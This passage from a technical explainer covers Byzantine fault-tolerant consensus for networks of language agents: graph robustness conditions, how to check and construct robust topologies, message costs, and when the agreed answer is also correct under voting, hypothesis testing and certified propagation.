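The graph need not be robust in every round. For broadcasting liars under the F-total bound, LeBlanc and colleagues proved that it is enough for the graph to be (F+1,F+1)-robust at least once in every stretch of some fixed number of rounds. For equivocators, (2F+1)-robustness at such intervals is enough. In a second simulation, they removed about half of the links in nine out of every ten rounds, and the agents still converged, but more slowly.

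This helps with slow language agents, which the relaying procedure had to treat as faulty. A filtering agent can instead treat a late message as a missing link for that round and continue with the values it has. The late agent doesn't count towards F, provided the remaining links are robust often enough.

The filter can work without a deadline for messages. Up to F of an agent's in-neighbours may never send anything, so the agent waits for messages from all but F of them and filters those. This requires more links, because the F missing messages may all be honest and the agent may discard F more. In the partition condition, Vaidya and colleagues replace F+1 in-neighbours with 2F+1. Each agent then needs at least 3F+1 in-neighbours, and the network needs more than 5F agents. For F = 1, the minimum is six agents instead of four.

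Vaidya and colleagues believed that the original condition is enough when messages may arrive late by at most a known number of rounds, but they did not prove this in either report.

### What a computer check of the proof corrected

In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) rewrote the main theorem for broadcasting liars in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They confirmed the theorem but found that its published version was ambiguous and its proof incomplete.

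The ambiguity was in the words "if and only if". The correct reading is that the honest agents converge for *every* set of liars and starting values if and only if the graph is (F+1,F+1)-robust. For a particular set of liars and starting values, they can converge even if the graph is not robust enough. In the eight-agent example, they agree from the beginning if both groups start at 0. A successful trial run with one set of values therefore doesn't show that a graph meets the condition.

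The proof had several gaps:

- LeBlanc and colleagues had called the proof that values stay in range straightforward and given only an outline. Tekriwal and colleagues supplied the full argument.
- The proof that robustness is enough used only the third of the three conditions in the definition of (r,s)-robustness. It also has to work when only the first or second holds.
- The proof that robustness is necessary described how liars could block agreement, but did not specify the weights. Tekriwal and colleagues constructed a complete counterexample.
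- The original paper defined weights only for honest agents. But a liar is an agent that departs from the update rule, and without weights there is no rule for it to depart from.

The formal proof is about 11,000 lines long and took six person-months, according to an anonymised version of *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*. It covers fixed graphs with at most F liars in the whole network, each sending the same value to all its neighbours, but it doesn't cover equivocators. The two groups that studied the condition for equivocators each proved it on paper, in different ways.

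The checked proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and the result can fail if agents round their values. Suppose the three agents from the first example keep only whole numbers and round halves up. A is at 0, B is at 1, and S sends both of them 0. A discards B's 1 and stays at 0. B discards one of the two zeros, averages the other with its own 1 to get 0.5, and rounds back up to 1. If S keeps broadcasting 0, A and B never agree, even though the theorem counts this graph as safe against a broadcasting liar. Language agents that exchange scores from 1 to 10 could get stuck in the same way, so the filter code should keep the decimals.

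## Checking a graph and building one that passes

Four checks show whether a graph withstands F equivocators. The first takes seconds and the last can take hours, so doing them in this order and stopping at the first failure saves time.

1. Count the agents. There must be at least 3F+1.
2. Count each agent's incoming links. Every agent needs at least 2F+1, whether it relays or filters.
3. Compute the connectivity. If links run both ways, it must be at least 2F+1.
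4. If the agents filter instead of relaying, test the robustness.

If agents relay over two-way links, the graph needs no check after the third, because the first and third together are Dolev's condition. A graph for filtering must also pass the third check, because *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) shows that the filter cannot withstand F equivocators on a graph with connectivity of 2F or less.

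Connectivity is quick to compute. For each pair of agents that are not neighbours, a standard algorithm finds the largest number of paths that share no relay, and the smallest of these numbers is the connectivity. If some links are one-way, connectivity can overstate how robust the graph is. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, give a graph that has connectivity 4 when link direction is ignored. The graph is only 1-robust, because it can be split into two groups in which each agent hears from only one agent outside its own group.

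The two groups of four from the discussion of filtering pass the first three checks for F = 1. Only the fourth check shows that the filter stalls on them.

### How the common shapes do

Many language-agent systems have a simple shape. A pipeline is a chain, a supervisor with several workers is a star, and supervisors who report to other supervisors form a tree. The table gives the figures for twelve agents with two-way links.

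| Shape | Links | Connectivity | Robustness | Equivocators withstood by relaying | Equivocators withstood by filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other tree | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two full groups of six, joined in pairs | 36 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Complete graph | 66 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

For F = 1, the second check requires three incoming links per agent, so the chain, star, tree and ring all fail it. An agent at the end of a chain or at the edge of a star has only one neighbour. If the agents relay, that neighbour controls everything the agent receives. If they filter, the agent discards its neighbour's value whenever it differs from its own, so it never changes its value. Two such agents that start with different values will never agree, even if no agent is faulty.

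Filtering can stall in a ring even without a liar. Suppose agents 1 to 6 start at 0 and agents 7 to 12 start at 10. Agent 6 hears 0 from agent 5 and 10 from agent 7, discards the 10 and stays at 0. The other agents on the two boundaries also discard the value that differs from their own, so no agent's value ever changes. A ring is enough for F = 1 only if the agents relay messages and a shared channel prevents equivocation.

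### Why the robustness test is slow

The definition of robustness covers every pair of groups that have no members in common. Each agent can be in the first group, the second group or neither, which gives $3^n$ arrangements. Without the arrangements that leave a group empty, and counting each pair once, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1}{2}.$$

This comes to 3,025 pairs for eight agents and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Each additional agent roughly triples the number.

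The exact condition for equivocators takes even longer to check, because the designer has to remove each possible set of F agents and test what remains. With twenty agents and F = 2, there are 190 sets to remove and about 37 billion pairs to check in total. With twelve agents and F = 1, there are only about a million pairs, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Most teams of language agents are small enough to test exhaustively.

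A fast method for checking r-robustness in every large graph is unlikely to exist. Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, note that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete. If a graph is not r-robust, this is easy to confirm by checking a pair of groups that fails the condition. Nobody knows a short proof for every graph that is r-robust. A method that always decided the question in polynomial time would also provide polynomial-time solutions to a large class of other problems for which none is known.

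Usevitch and Panagou therefore use an integer programming solver for the search. Variables equal to 0 or 1 record which agents are in each group. In any pair of groups, some member has the most neighbours outside its own group. The solver searches for the pair in which that number is smallest, and this smallest number is the robustness. It can rule out many pairs without examining each one. On a desktop computer, it found the robustness of all 16,800 test graphs, which had up to 25 agents, within the limit of about 17 minutes per graph. Finding the (r,s)-robustness took longer, and the solver ran out of time on 62 graphs.

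The solver also produces a lower bound on the graph's robustness that rises as it works. If a designer needs a 5-robust graph, the solver can stop as soon as the bound reaches 5, even if the graph's exact robustness is still unknown. An exhaustive search has to check every pair before it can confirm that the graph is 5-robust, because the last pair might be the one that fails.

Checking one group at a time gives a simpler lower bound on robustness. If every group containing up to half the agents has a member with r neighbours outside the group, the graph is r-robust, because at least one of any two separate groups is that small. For twenty agents, this means checking 616,665 groups instead of 1.7 billion pairs. A graph that fails this stricter test may still be r-robust.

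Another bound uses the Laplacian, a matrix that has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for each link. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) cites a result that a graph's robustness is at least half the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, rounded up. This bound is very fast to compute but too low for sparse graphs. Unless the graph is complete, the eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. A single agent with three neighbours therefore keeps the bound at 2 or below, even if the graph is 3-robust.

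Counting links is also a quick way to rule out some graphs. Lee and Panagou proved that an r-robust graph has at least 3r(r−1)/2 links, so a graph with fewer than 30 links cannot be 5-robust.

### Patterns whose robustness is already known

A designer can avoid the test by choosing a pattern whose robustness is already known. In a circulant graph, the agents stand in a circle and each one receives messages from the k agents before it. Usevitch and Panagou proved that the graph's robustness is at least k/2, rounded up, however many agents there are. With k = 5 the graph is 3-robust, which is enough for one equivocator. In general, k = 4F+1 is enough for F equivocators.

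The case k = 5 shows why. If the graph were not 3-robust, there would be two non-empty groups in which every member hears from at least three agents of its own group. For any member of the second group, at least three of the five agents before it are in the second group, so at most two are in the first. As we move round the circle from that member, the number of first-group agents among the previous five can rise only after we pass a first-group member, and such a member needs three of them before it. The number therefore never reaches three, so the first group has no members, which is a contradiction.

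Robots spread over an area can also be linked according to their positions. In *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give each robot the territory closer to it than to any other robot, and link robots whose territories border each other. They prove that this graph is (2,2)-robust, which is enough to withstand one broadcasting liar. If each robot is also linked to its neighbours' neighbours, the graph is (3,3)-robust and can withstand one equivocator.

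The extra links can do harm if F is too low. In a simulation, Saulnier and colleagues placed two liars among 100 robots that filtered with F = 1. On the sparser graph, the honest robots still agreed on a value within their starting range. On the denser graph, they moved towards one liar's value. Both liars can be neighbours of the same robot on the denser graph, and with F = 1 that robot can't reject them both.

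### Growing a graph from a small core

LeBlanc and colleagues describe a way to add agents to a robust graph without making it less robust. For F = 1, the graph can start with five fully linked agents, which form a 3-robust graph with ten links. Each new agent, added one at a time, then links to any three agents already in the graph. Seven new agents add 21 links, so a network of twelve has 31 links instead of the 66 in a complete graph.

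To see why the graph stays 3-robust, take any two separate groups after a newcomer, N, has joined.

- If N is in neither group, one of them already had a member with three neighbours outside it, and still does.
- If N is alone in its group, its own three neighbours are all outside.
- If N is in a group with others, leave N out for a moment. One of the two groups has a member with three older agents as neighbours outside its group. Putting N back doesn't move any of those three agents into the group.

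The newcomers' choice of neighbours affects the load on each agent and how many faults the graph can withstand. If all seven join the same three core agents, those three have eleven neighbours each, and any value can reach any agent in two steps. But because each of the three is connected to every other agent, any two faulty agents leave at least one honest agent with two faulty neighbours, so the graph can withstand only one fault in total.

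Alternatively, each newcomer can join the three agents that came just before it. No agent then has more than seven neighbours, but a value takes four steps to get from agent 12 to agent 1. This layout can sometimes withstand two equivocators. For example, if agents 1 and 10 are faulty, no honest agent has both as neighbours, so the faults are 1-local and the guarantee still holds.

The core can be smaller than five, because four fully linked agents already meet the exact condition for one equivocator. For any F, a designer can start with 3F+1 fully linked agents and link each newcomer to 2F+1 earlier ones. If F agents are then removed, at least 2F+1 of the core remain, and they are (F+1)-robust. Each remaining newcomer has lost at most F links and still has F+1. By the same argument as before, everything that remains is (F+1)-robust, as the exact condition requires. The number of links is

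$$\frac{3F(3F+1)}{2} + (n-3F-1)(2F+1).$$

For twelve agents, this gives 30 links when F = 1, 46 when F = 2 and 59 when F = 3. No graph of twelve agents can withstand four equivocators.

Relaying needs fewer links. Two rings of six, with each agent linked to its counterpart in the other ring, have connectivity 3 and 18 links. Connectivity 3 is enough for one equivocator, and 18 links is the minimum because every agent must have at least three neighbours. However, relaying sends far more messages over those links. If the twelve agents use the basic procedure to settle all their votes, and agents that aren't neighbours send each other three copies of every message, they transmit at least 6,700 messages.

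### The sparsest graphs at the ceiling

The robustness of a graph with n agents can be at most γ, which is n/2 rounded up. This is because, when the agents are split into two groups of nearly equal size, no agent can have more neighbours outside its group than the other group has members. A complete graph reaches this limit, but *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) presents graphs that reach it with the fewest possible links.

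- If n is odd, link γ+1 agents to one another, then link each of the others to any γ of them.
- If n is even, choose γ agents and link each of them to everyone. Then remove the link between ⌈(γ−2)/2⌉ separate pairs of those γ agents, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

Nine agents can be 5-robust with 30 of the 36 possible links, but not with fewer. The proof first shows that six of the agents must all be linked to one another, which takes 15 links. Each of these six has at most three neighbours outside the group, so 5-robustness requires one of the other three agents to have at least five links to the six. That agent then joins the six, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining two agents, then to the last one. Each of the three adds at least five links, which brings the total to at least 30.

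Five agents need nine links to be 3-robust, so one of the ten links in the five-agent core above is unnecessary. Removing it gives the same 30-link total as starting with a core of four.

A graph of twelve agents can reach the maximum robustness of 6 with 49 links. That graph withstands two equivocators, while the complete graph, which is also 6-robust, withstands three. The 49-link graph can't withstand three because six of its agents have only six neighbours each, and withstanding three requires seven. Robustness alone therefore doesn't determine how many equivocators a graph withstands. Withstanding two doesn't require maximum robustness, since the 46-link graph is enough.

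A network can leave out far fewer links when the liars broadcast. Among twelve agents, the filter can withstand up to five broadcasting liars, but Lee and Panagou show that withstanding five takes 63 of the 66 possible links. With an odd number of agents, withstanding the largest number of liars the filter can handle requires every link.

A minimal graph has no spare links. Lee and Panagou simulated networks of nine and ten agents with two equivocators. The honest agents reached agreement with every link in place, but failed to when a single link was lost. A few extra links are worth having in a system where permissions change or connections fail.

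### Repairing a graph that fails

When a graph fails a robustness test, the test produces a pair of groups in which no agent has enough neighbours outside its own group, which shows the designer where new links are needed. For the two groups of four, two links that share no agents, such as 1 with 6 and 3 with 8, were enough for F = 1.

Adding a few links per participant can also help in a large network. The XRP Ledger is a payment network in which each participant chooses a list of others to trust and needs a large share of them, such as 80%, to agree. *Improving the Robustness of the XRP Ledger Network via Edge Augmentation Strategies* (2026) reports that adding about three links per participant worked at least as well as rearranging the existing ones. The paper used its own measures rather than r-robustness, so the result doesn't show how many links the filter would need.

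If the designer can't add links, they can make some agents trustworthy instead. In *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (2023), the trusted agents form a connected backbone, and every ordinary agent has at least one of them as a neighbour. If agents never discard a trusted neighbour's value, information can always spread along the backbone. In the two groups of four, trusting agents 1 and 5 is enough, because they are linked to each other and every other agent is a neighbour of at least one of them.

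The shape of the graph determines how many agents this takes. A star needs only its centre, which then acts much like a trusted counter. A ring of twelve needs ten, because they must form a connected stretch that comes within one step of every agent.

*Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) describes an organisation that keeps part of its network more secure, for instance by verifying the hardware. A system prompt that tells an agent to be honest does not make it trusted in this sense. The other agents must also use the trusted ones. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018), human players tried to reach consensus while knowing that certain players were on their side. This knowledge made almost no difference overall, but it helped when there were five adversaries and the players could message each other. Players had no fixed rule for using what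 they knew, and language agents without one might do no better.

The third repair keeps the links and the level of trust but lets each value travel further. In Yuan and Ishii's multi-hop filter, agents relay each value for up to l hops, along with the path it has taken. With l = 1 this is the ordinary filter. With more hops, discarding F values from each end is no longer enough. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) explains that a faulty agent can alter every value it relays as well as its own, so F faulty agents can produce more than F false values.

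An agent therefore uses the paths that values took to decide which ones to discard. It starts with the highest value and works down toward its own, discarding values as long as some set of F agents could have produced or altered all the discarded ones. It does the same from the lowest value up, then averages the remaining values.

In the two groups of four, with F = 1 and two hops, agent 1 starts at 0 and receives seven copies of the value 1. Four come from or through agent 5, and the other three come from agents 6, 7 and 8 by way of agents 2, 3 and 4. No single agent could have faked all seven, so agent 1 can discard at most four and has to move towards 1. The 16 original links are now enough to withstand one equivocator.

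The only change to the exact graph condition is that, after removing any possible set of faulty agents, some member of one of the two groups must have F+1 *separate paths* of at most l hops from outside its group, instead of F+1 neighbours there. With no limit on hops and two-way links, this is the same as Dolev's condition for relaying. A designer can therefore set the hop limit anywhere from purely local filtering to full relaying. One of Yuan and Ishii's examples, with seven agents, fails with one hop and succeeds with two, while an earlier method that floods the whole network would need six hops.

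The multi-hop filter also tolerates late messages. Agents use the latest value they have from each path, and Yuan and Ishii proved that the graph condition stays the same as long as delays have a limit, even if the agents don't know it. The result includes l = 1, so it confirms for this filter what Vaidya and colleagues believed but had not proved.

One drawback is that agents must know the network's links up to l hops away. Another is that the F-local bound becomes harder to meet, because it limits the number of faulty agents within l hops of each agent instead of only among its direct neighbors.

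| Repair to the two groups of four | Links | Messages per round | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more links | 18 | 36 | The new pairs can communicate |
| Trusting agents 1 and 5 | 16 | 32 | Neither of the two ever fails |
| Filtering over two hops | 16 | 64, carrying 128 values | Agents know the links up to two hops away |

For the last row, we assume that each agent puts all the values it relays to a neighbour into one message. Adding two links, when possible, is the simplest repair. It requires four more messages per round but no change to the filter.

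### The cost in messages and model calls

Each two-way link carries two messages per round, so the number of links determines the traffic. The table compares four graphs, each with twelve agents that filter over a single hop.

| Graph | Messages per round | Most messages any agent reads | Equivocators withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 132 | 11 | 3 |
| Core of seven, five links per newcomer | 92 | 11 or fewer | 2 |
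| Core of five, three links per newcomer | 62 | 7 to 11 | 1 |
| Circulant, k = 5 | 60 | 5 | 1 |

The circulant graph spreads the load evenly, but its links run one way, so it is unsuitable where agents have to reply to agents that message them.

If the agents exchange numbers and ordinary code does the filtering, the whole process takes twelve model calls on any of these graphs.

The network uses more computation if each model reads its neighbours' answers and writes a new one every round. That takes twelve calls per round on any graph, but the prompts get longer as the number of links grows. If each answer is 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the agents together read 66,000 tokens of answers per round on the complete graph and 31,000 on the graph with 31 links. If agents also make a separate call to judge each answer they receive, that adds one call per message,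 or 132 per round on the complete graph and 62 on the other.

A sparse graph may need more rounds, which can reduce the saving. If the complete graph takes ten rounds and the sparse one fifteen, the agents write 180 answers instead of 120, though they still read fewer tokens in total. The proven limits on the number of rounds are too loose to show which graph is cheaper to run, so a designer has to simulate the filter on both.

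## When the agreed answer is also correct

If a graph passes the checks, the honest agents are guaranteed to agree on a value within the range of their starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues treat this range rule as a safety condition for systems whose designer knows that every value in the range is safe. The rule gives much weaker protection if only one value in the range is right, or if the group acts when the agreed value is on one side of a threshold but not the other.

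### A liar who decides without leaving the range

Five agents, all linked to one another, estimate the probability that a change to a program is safe. A, B and C put it at 0.9, D puts it at 0.1, and S is a liar. They use the W-MSR filter with F = 1 and equal weights, and will release the change if they end above 0.7.

Suppose S always repeats the lowest honest value. In the first round, A receives two 0.9s and two 0.1s, can discard only one of the 0.1s, and moves to 0.7. D discards one of the three 0.9s it receives and moves to 0.5. If S repeats the highest honest value instead, A discards D's 0.1 and stays at 0.9, and D moves up to join the others.

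| Round | S repeats the lowest: A, B, C | S repeats the lowest: D | S repeats the highest: A, B, C | S repeats the highest: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.9 | 0.888 |
| Limit | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When S repeats the lowest value, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and the honest values meet at

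$$0.9 - 0.2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \approx 0.633.$$

S can therefore block the release or force it, and both outcomes satisfy agreement and validity. A shared channel wouldn't prevent this, because S sends everyone the same number. Each number also matches an honest agent's, so it doesn't look suspicious. S couldn't change the outcome if all the honest agents had started on the same side of 0.7, since the range rule would have kept them there.

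The range rule excludes less as honest agents disagree more. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) found that the rule excluded almost nothing for written answers, because the honest agents' answers differed so much that attackers' answers fell within their range.

Relaying gives S less influence here. If all the honest agents hold the same list of starting values, they can take the median, which is 0.9 whatever S sends, because the middle of the five values is always the second- or third-lowest honest one and both are 0.9. *SENATE* (2018), a design for wireless networks, uses a general form of this guarantee called median validity, which requires the result to lie within F places of the honest agents' median.

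But D may be the only agent that has read the security report. Its estimate of 0.1 is then the best in the group, and the median ignores it. The filter also ignores it, even if S crashes and sends nothing, because A, B and C each discard D's value as the lowest they receive.

The group can reach the correct answer only if the honest agents' information supports it and the procedure gives that information enough weight to overcome F liars. How hard this is depends on whether most agents can judge the question themselves, several agents each hold part of the evidence, or only one agent knows the answer.

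### When the honest majority wins a vote

For a yes-or-no question, the agents can settle every vote by relaying and then choose the most frequent answer, a standard construction that *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes. If a honest agents favour one answer and b favour the other, the F faulty agents can do no worse than all vote with the smaller side. The honest majority is therefore sure to win if

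$$a > b + F,$$

which means that its answer has the support of more than half of *all* the agents, including the faulty ones. With nine agents and F = 2, an honest split of 5–2 is safe, but 4–3 is not.

No other counting rule can protect the 4–3 majority. If four honest agents vote "yes", three vote "no", and both liars vote "no", the tally is 4–5. The tally is also 4–5 if two honest agents vote "yes", five vote "no", and both liars vote "yes". The agents receive the same votes in both cases, but the honest majority is for "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. *Byzantine-Resilient Population Protocols* (2021) uses this argument for agents that interact in pairs, where faulty agents can also pass for honest supporters of the minority.

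If the winning answer leads by more than F votes, the group can at least be sure that most honest agents supported it, even if every liar did too. In the group of nine, a 6–3 tally meets this condition but a 5–4 tally does not. The group can treat a narrower result as undecided and look for more evidence.

Xu and Ounis audited their own protocol, which had no such rule, and found that it could certify the verdict of an honest minority. Five of eight honest agents voted that the evidence on a claim was insufficient, and three voted that it supported the claim. Two faulty agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at 5–5. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for that verdict. The protocol also checks whether the agents' reasoning is similar, but Xu and Ounis proved that this adds no protection for the verdict, because the lead already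 exceeds F whenever the check guarantees a valid verdict.

The repair requires a lead of at least one vote. In tests, it eliminated invalid verdicts and lowered the decision rate by at most two percentage points. But a lead of one is not enough in general, because two liars can turn an honest 4–3 majority into a 4–5 loss.

With more than two options, the leader must lead each rival by more than F honest votes. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) defines a looser guarantee, which lets the chosen option trail any rival by at most δ honest votes. Counting the votes in a common list achieves this with δ = F, because F liars can make up a deficit of at most F votes.

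Many procedures guarantee only Liu's version of validity, which protects the honest agents' answer if they all start with the same one. Civit and Gilbert (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, call this strong validity. For yes-or-no votes, the range rule is equivalent, because a split honest group contains both possible answers. A single honest dissenter therefore removes the protection. If the honest agents split 6–1, a procedure that guarantees only strong validity may return the dissenter's answer, whereas a count of all the votes cannot. Weakening the validity rule also reduces the number of messages only so far. Civit and Gilbert proved that under any non-trivial rule, this number must grow at least with the square of the number of faulty agents.

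Even a guaranteed majority of honest agents can choose the wrong answer, because honest agents make mistakes. Suppose seven honest agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right 97% of the time. If two liars also vote, always for the wrong answer, the right answer needs five of the seven honest votes to win, which happens only 85% of the time. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures would probably be lower.

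### When the evidence is spread across agents

Sometimes no agent can answer the question alone. One agent may have evidence that rules out a network fault, while another has evidence that rules out a software fault. Researchers in distributed hypothesis testing study when such agents can all pick the true answer, called the true hypothesis, from a fixed list.

In the standard model, each agent receives a new private observation every round and knows how likely each possible observation is under each hypothesis. Let $\ell_i(w \mid \theta)$ be the probability that agent i observes w if θ is true. Agent i can tell $\theta_p$ from $\theta_q$ if

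$$D_i(\theta_p, \theta_q) = \sum_w \ell_i(w \mid \theta_p) \log \frac{\ell_i(w \mid \theta_p)}{\ell_i(w \mid \theta_q)} > 0.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly an observation favours $\theta_p$ on average when $\theta_p$ is true. If it is zero, the agent's evidence has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so the agent has to rely on other agents to tell them apart.

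Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, add evidence to the filter. For every pair of hypotheses, each agent keeps a score that is positive when it favours the first and negative when it favours the second. In each round it discards the F highest and F lowest scores from its neighbours, averages the rest with its own, and adds the weight of its own evidence:

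$$r_i[t] = \frac{r_i[t-1] + \sum_{j \in K_i[t]} r_j[t-1]}{|K_i[t]| + 1} + \log \frac{\ell_i(e_i[t] \mid \theta_1)}{\ell_i(e_i[t] \mid \theta_2)}.$$

Here $K_i[t]$ is the set of neighbours whose scores agent i kept, and $e_i[t]$ is everything it has observed so far. The ordinary filter can only mix the starting values, but here new evidence keeps changing the scores through the last term, so the score of the true hypothesis against any other grows without limit.

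As with the ordinary filter, the graph condition requires that some group of agents can still reach everyone else when up to F agents drop out and each of the others loses up to F incoming links. For every pair of hypotheses, that group must now also include an agent whose evidence distinguishes the two. This is because liars can make the filter behave as if those links were missing, which leaves the group to find the truth without help. Su and Vaidya show that no learning rule based on this kind of consensus can work under a weaker condition.

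Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, use a rule that doesn't average at all. Each agent keeps a local belief, based only on its own observations, and an actual belief, which it sends to its neighbours. It updates the actual belief in each hypothesis as follows:

1. It discards the F highest and F lowest of its neighbours' beliefs in that hypothesis.
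2. It takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own local belief.
3. It rescales the results so that its beliefs in all the hypotheses add up to 1.

An agent with fewer than 2F+1 neighbours ignores them and uses only its local belief.

Suppose an agent has no evidence on whether a delivery is late, so its local belief is 0.5. With F = 1, two informed neighbours give "late" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, and a liar gives it 0.9. The agent discards the lowest and highest values, which leaves 0.1, and keeps that because it is lower than its own 0.5. For "on time" it receives 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. Discarding the extremes leaves 0.9, so the agent uses its own 0.5, which is lower. After rescaling, its belief in "late" is 0.17. Taking the minimum lets a well-founded low belief spread from agent to agent, and discarding the extremes stops a single liar from eliminating the truth by reporting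 a low belief in it.

The rule works if, for every pair of hypotheses, any group of agents that cannot tell the two apart has a member with at least 2F+1 neighbours outside the group. For each pair, a designer can test this quickly by marking the agents that can tell the two hypotheses apart, then repeatedly marking any agent with at least 2F+1 marked neighbours. The condition holds if this eventually marks every agent for every pair.

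At least 2F+1 agents must therefore be able to distinguish each pair, unless every agent can. If only 2F could, F of them might be lying, and an agent without evidence would hear F informed agents on each side.

The position of the informed agents matters as well as their number. Suppose F = 1 and the network is the two groups of four with the two added links, 1 with 6 and 3 with 8. If only agents 1, 3 and 6 are informed, the marking reaches everyone. If agents 1 to 4 are informed, the marking stops at once, because no agent in the other group has more than two neighbours among them. This second arrangement still satisfies Su and Vaidya's condition, because removing one equivocator and one link per agent can't cut off the other group. Their condition is less strict, but checking it directly means trying every possible removal.

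In a simulation by Mitra and colleagues, nine agents had to choose among three hypotheses, and only agents 1 to 3 could tell the first from the second. Agent 5, a liar, assigned 10% to the true hypothesis and 45% to each of the others. Two standard averaging rules never corrected for this influence, while the filtered minimum led agent 7 to the truth. The proof guarantees that a false hypothesis fades at least as fast as the least informative honest source could eliminate it when liars are present, and at least as fast as the most informative source could when there are none.

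These guarantees depend on a steady supply of observations. A language agent that reads a report once and then discusses it has only one observation, and rereading the report adds no evidence. If the agent treated each reading as new evidence, its confidence would grow without limit, however weak the report was.

### When one agent knows the answer

If a single agent has read the security report, the others can't combine evidence, because they have none. They need a way to learn what the report found without believing a liar's version of it. Certified propagation does this when the informed agent, called the source, is honest:

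1. The source sends its claim to its neighbours, which accept it directly.
2. Any other agent accepts a claim once F+1 of its neighbours have repeated it.
3. An agent that accepts a claim passes it on once and then stops.

Under the F-local bound, at least one of those F+1 neighbours is honest. The agents don't need to know any routes through the network. The algorithm in *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari, 2012) comes from a 2004 paper by Koo, who studied it on an infinite grid. In 2005, Pelc and Peleg gave a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for it to work on a graph, but the two did not match.

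Tseng and colleagues found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It applies to every way of removing an F-local set of suspects and splitting the other agents into two groups, with the source in the first and at least one agent in the second. The second group must contain a neighbour of the source, or an agent with at least F+1 in-neighbours in the first group. Otherwise the claim can reach everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

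Checking this exactly is NP-hard, according to *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* (2018), but marking agents again gives two quick tests. Both start by marking the source and its neighbours, then keep marking any agent with at least k marked neighbours. The graph works if every agent ends up marked with k = 2F+1, and it fails if any agent stays unmarked with k = F+1.

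For F = 1, the tests are inconclusive for the original two groups of four. If agent 1 is the source, agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 hear it directly. Agents 6, 7 and 8 each have two of these as neighbours, which is enough for k = 2 but not for k = 3. The network fails the exact condition because, if agent 5 is faulty and stays silent, agents 6, 7 and 8 each hear the claim from only one neighbour and never accept it. With the two added links, all honest agents accept the claim from any honest source.

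In a variant by Tseng and colleagues, an agent doesn't need to know F. It runs the rule for every possible value of F at once and keeps the answer from the highest value that produced one. A value that is too high may produce no answer, but it can't produce a false one. The basic method also doesn't need deadlines, because a slow message only delays acceptance.

All this depends on the source being honest. A source that equivocates can get different parts of the network to accept different claims, because its neighbours believe it without checking. On a shared channel, with a default value in case the source stays silent, the same graph condition ensures that everyone accepts the same claim, but that claim may be a lie. When an agent hears the claim from ten neighbours, they are all repeating one source, so the agent can be more certain of what the source said but not that it is true.

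### Honest agents who share an error

One objection to all these methods is that honest agents who share an error will agree on it. This is true of voting and filtering. If seven honest agents hold the same false belief and two liars vote for the truth, strong validity requires the group to choose the false answer. An honest agent sends the same messages whether its belief is true or false, so changing the links between agents cannot reveal the mistake.

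Counting the mistaken agents as faulty helps only if F covers them all, which it can't when every model makes the same mistake.

Hypothesis testing offers more, because its theorems do show that the agents find the truth. Mitra and colleagues even allow different agents' observations to be correlated within a round, since later observations eventually outweigh a run of misleading ones. But the theorems assume that every honest agent interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose agents test whether a program is sound, and believe that a sound program passes 90% of tests and a broken one 40%. The program is sound, but the tests are unreliable and it passes only 60%. After twelve passes in twenty tests, an agent that started undecided puts the odds that the program is broken at 100 to 1. Every other honest agent with the same beliefs about the tests will tend towards the same conclusion, and further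 tests will make them all more certain.

The list of hypotheses can be wrong too. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't, in general, handle a case where no single hypothesis fits what all the agents observe.

A designer therefore must handle shared errors outside the agreement procedure, by giving the agents evidence that doesn't depend on their common assumptions. In the example, someone could run the tests on programs already proved sound and measure how often those programs pass. If at least 2F+1 agents make that measurement themselves, and the graph meets the marking condition, F liars cannot stop the others from learning the result.

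## Filtering written answers instead of numbers

The W-MSR filter only works on answers that have an order, and written answers have none. Suppose several agents diagnosing a payment system failure propose an expired certificate, a full disk and a faulty update. None of these is the highest or the lowest. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 doesn't help, because an agent that averages a 1 and a 3 gets 2, the full disk, which neither sender proposed.

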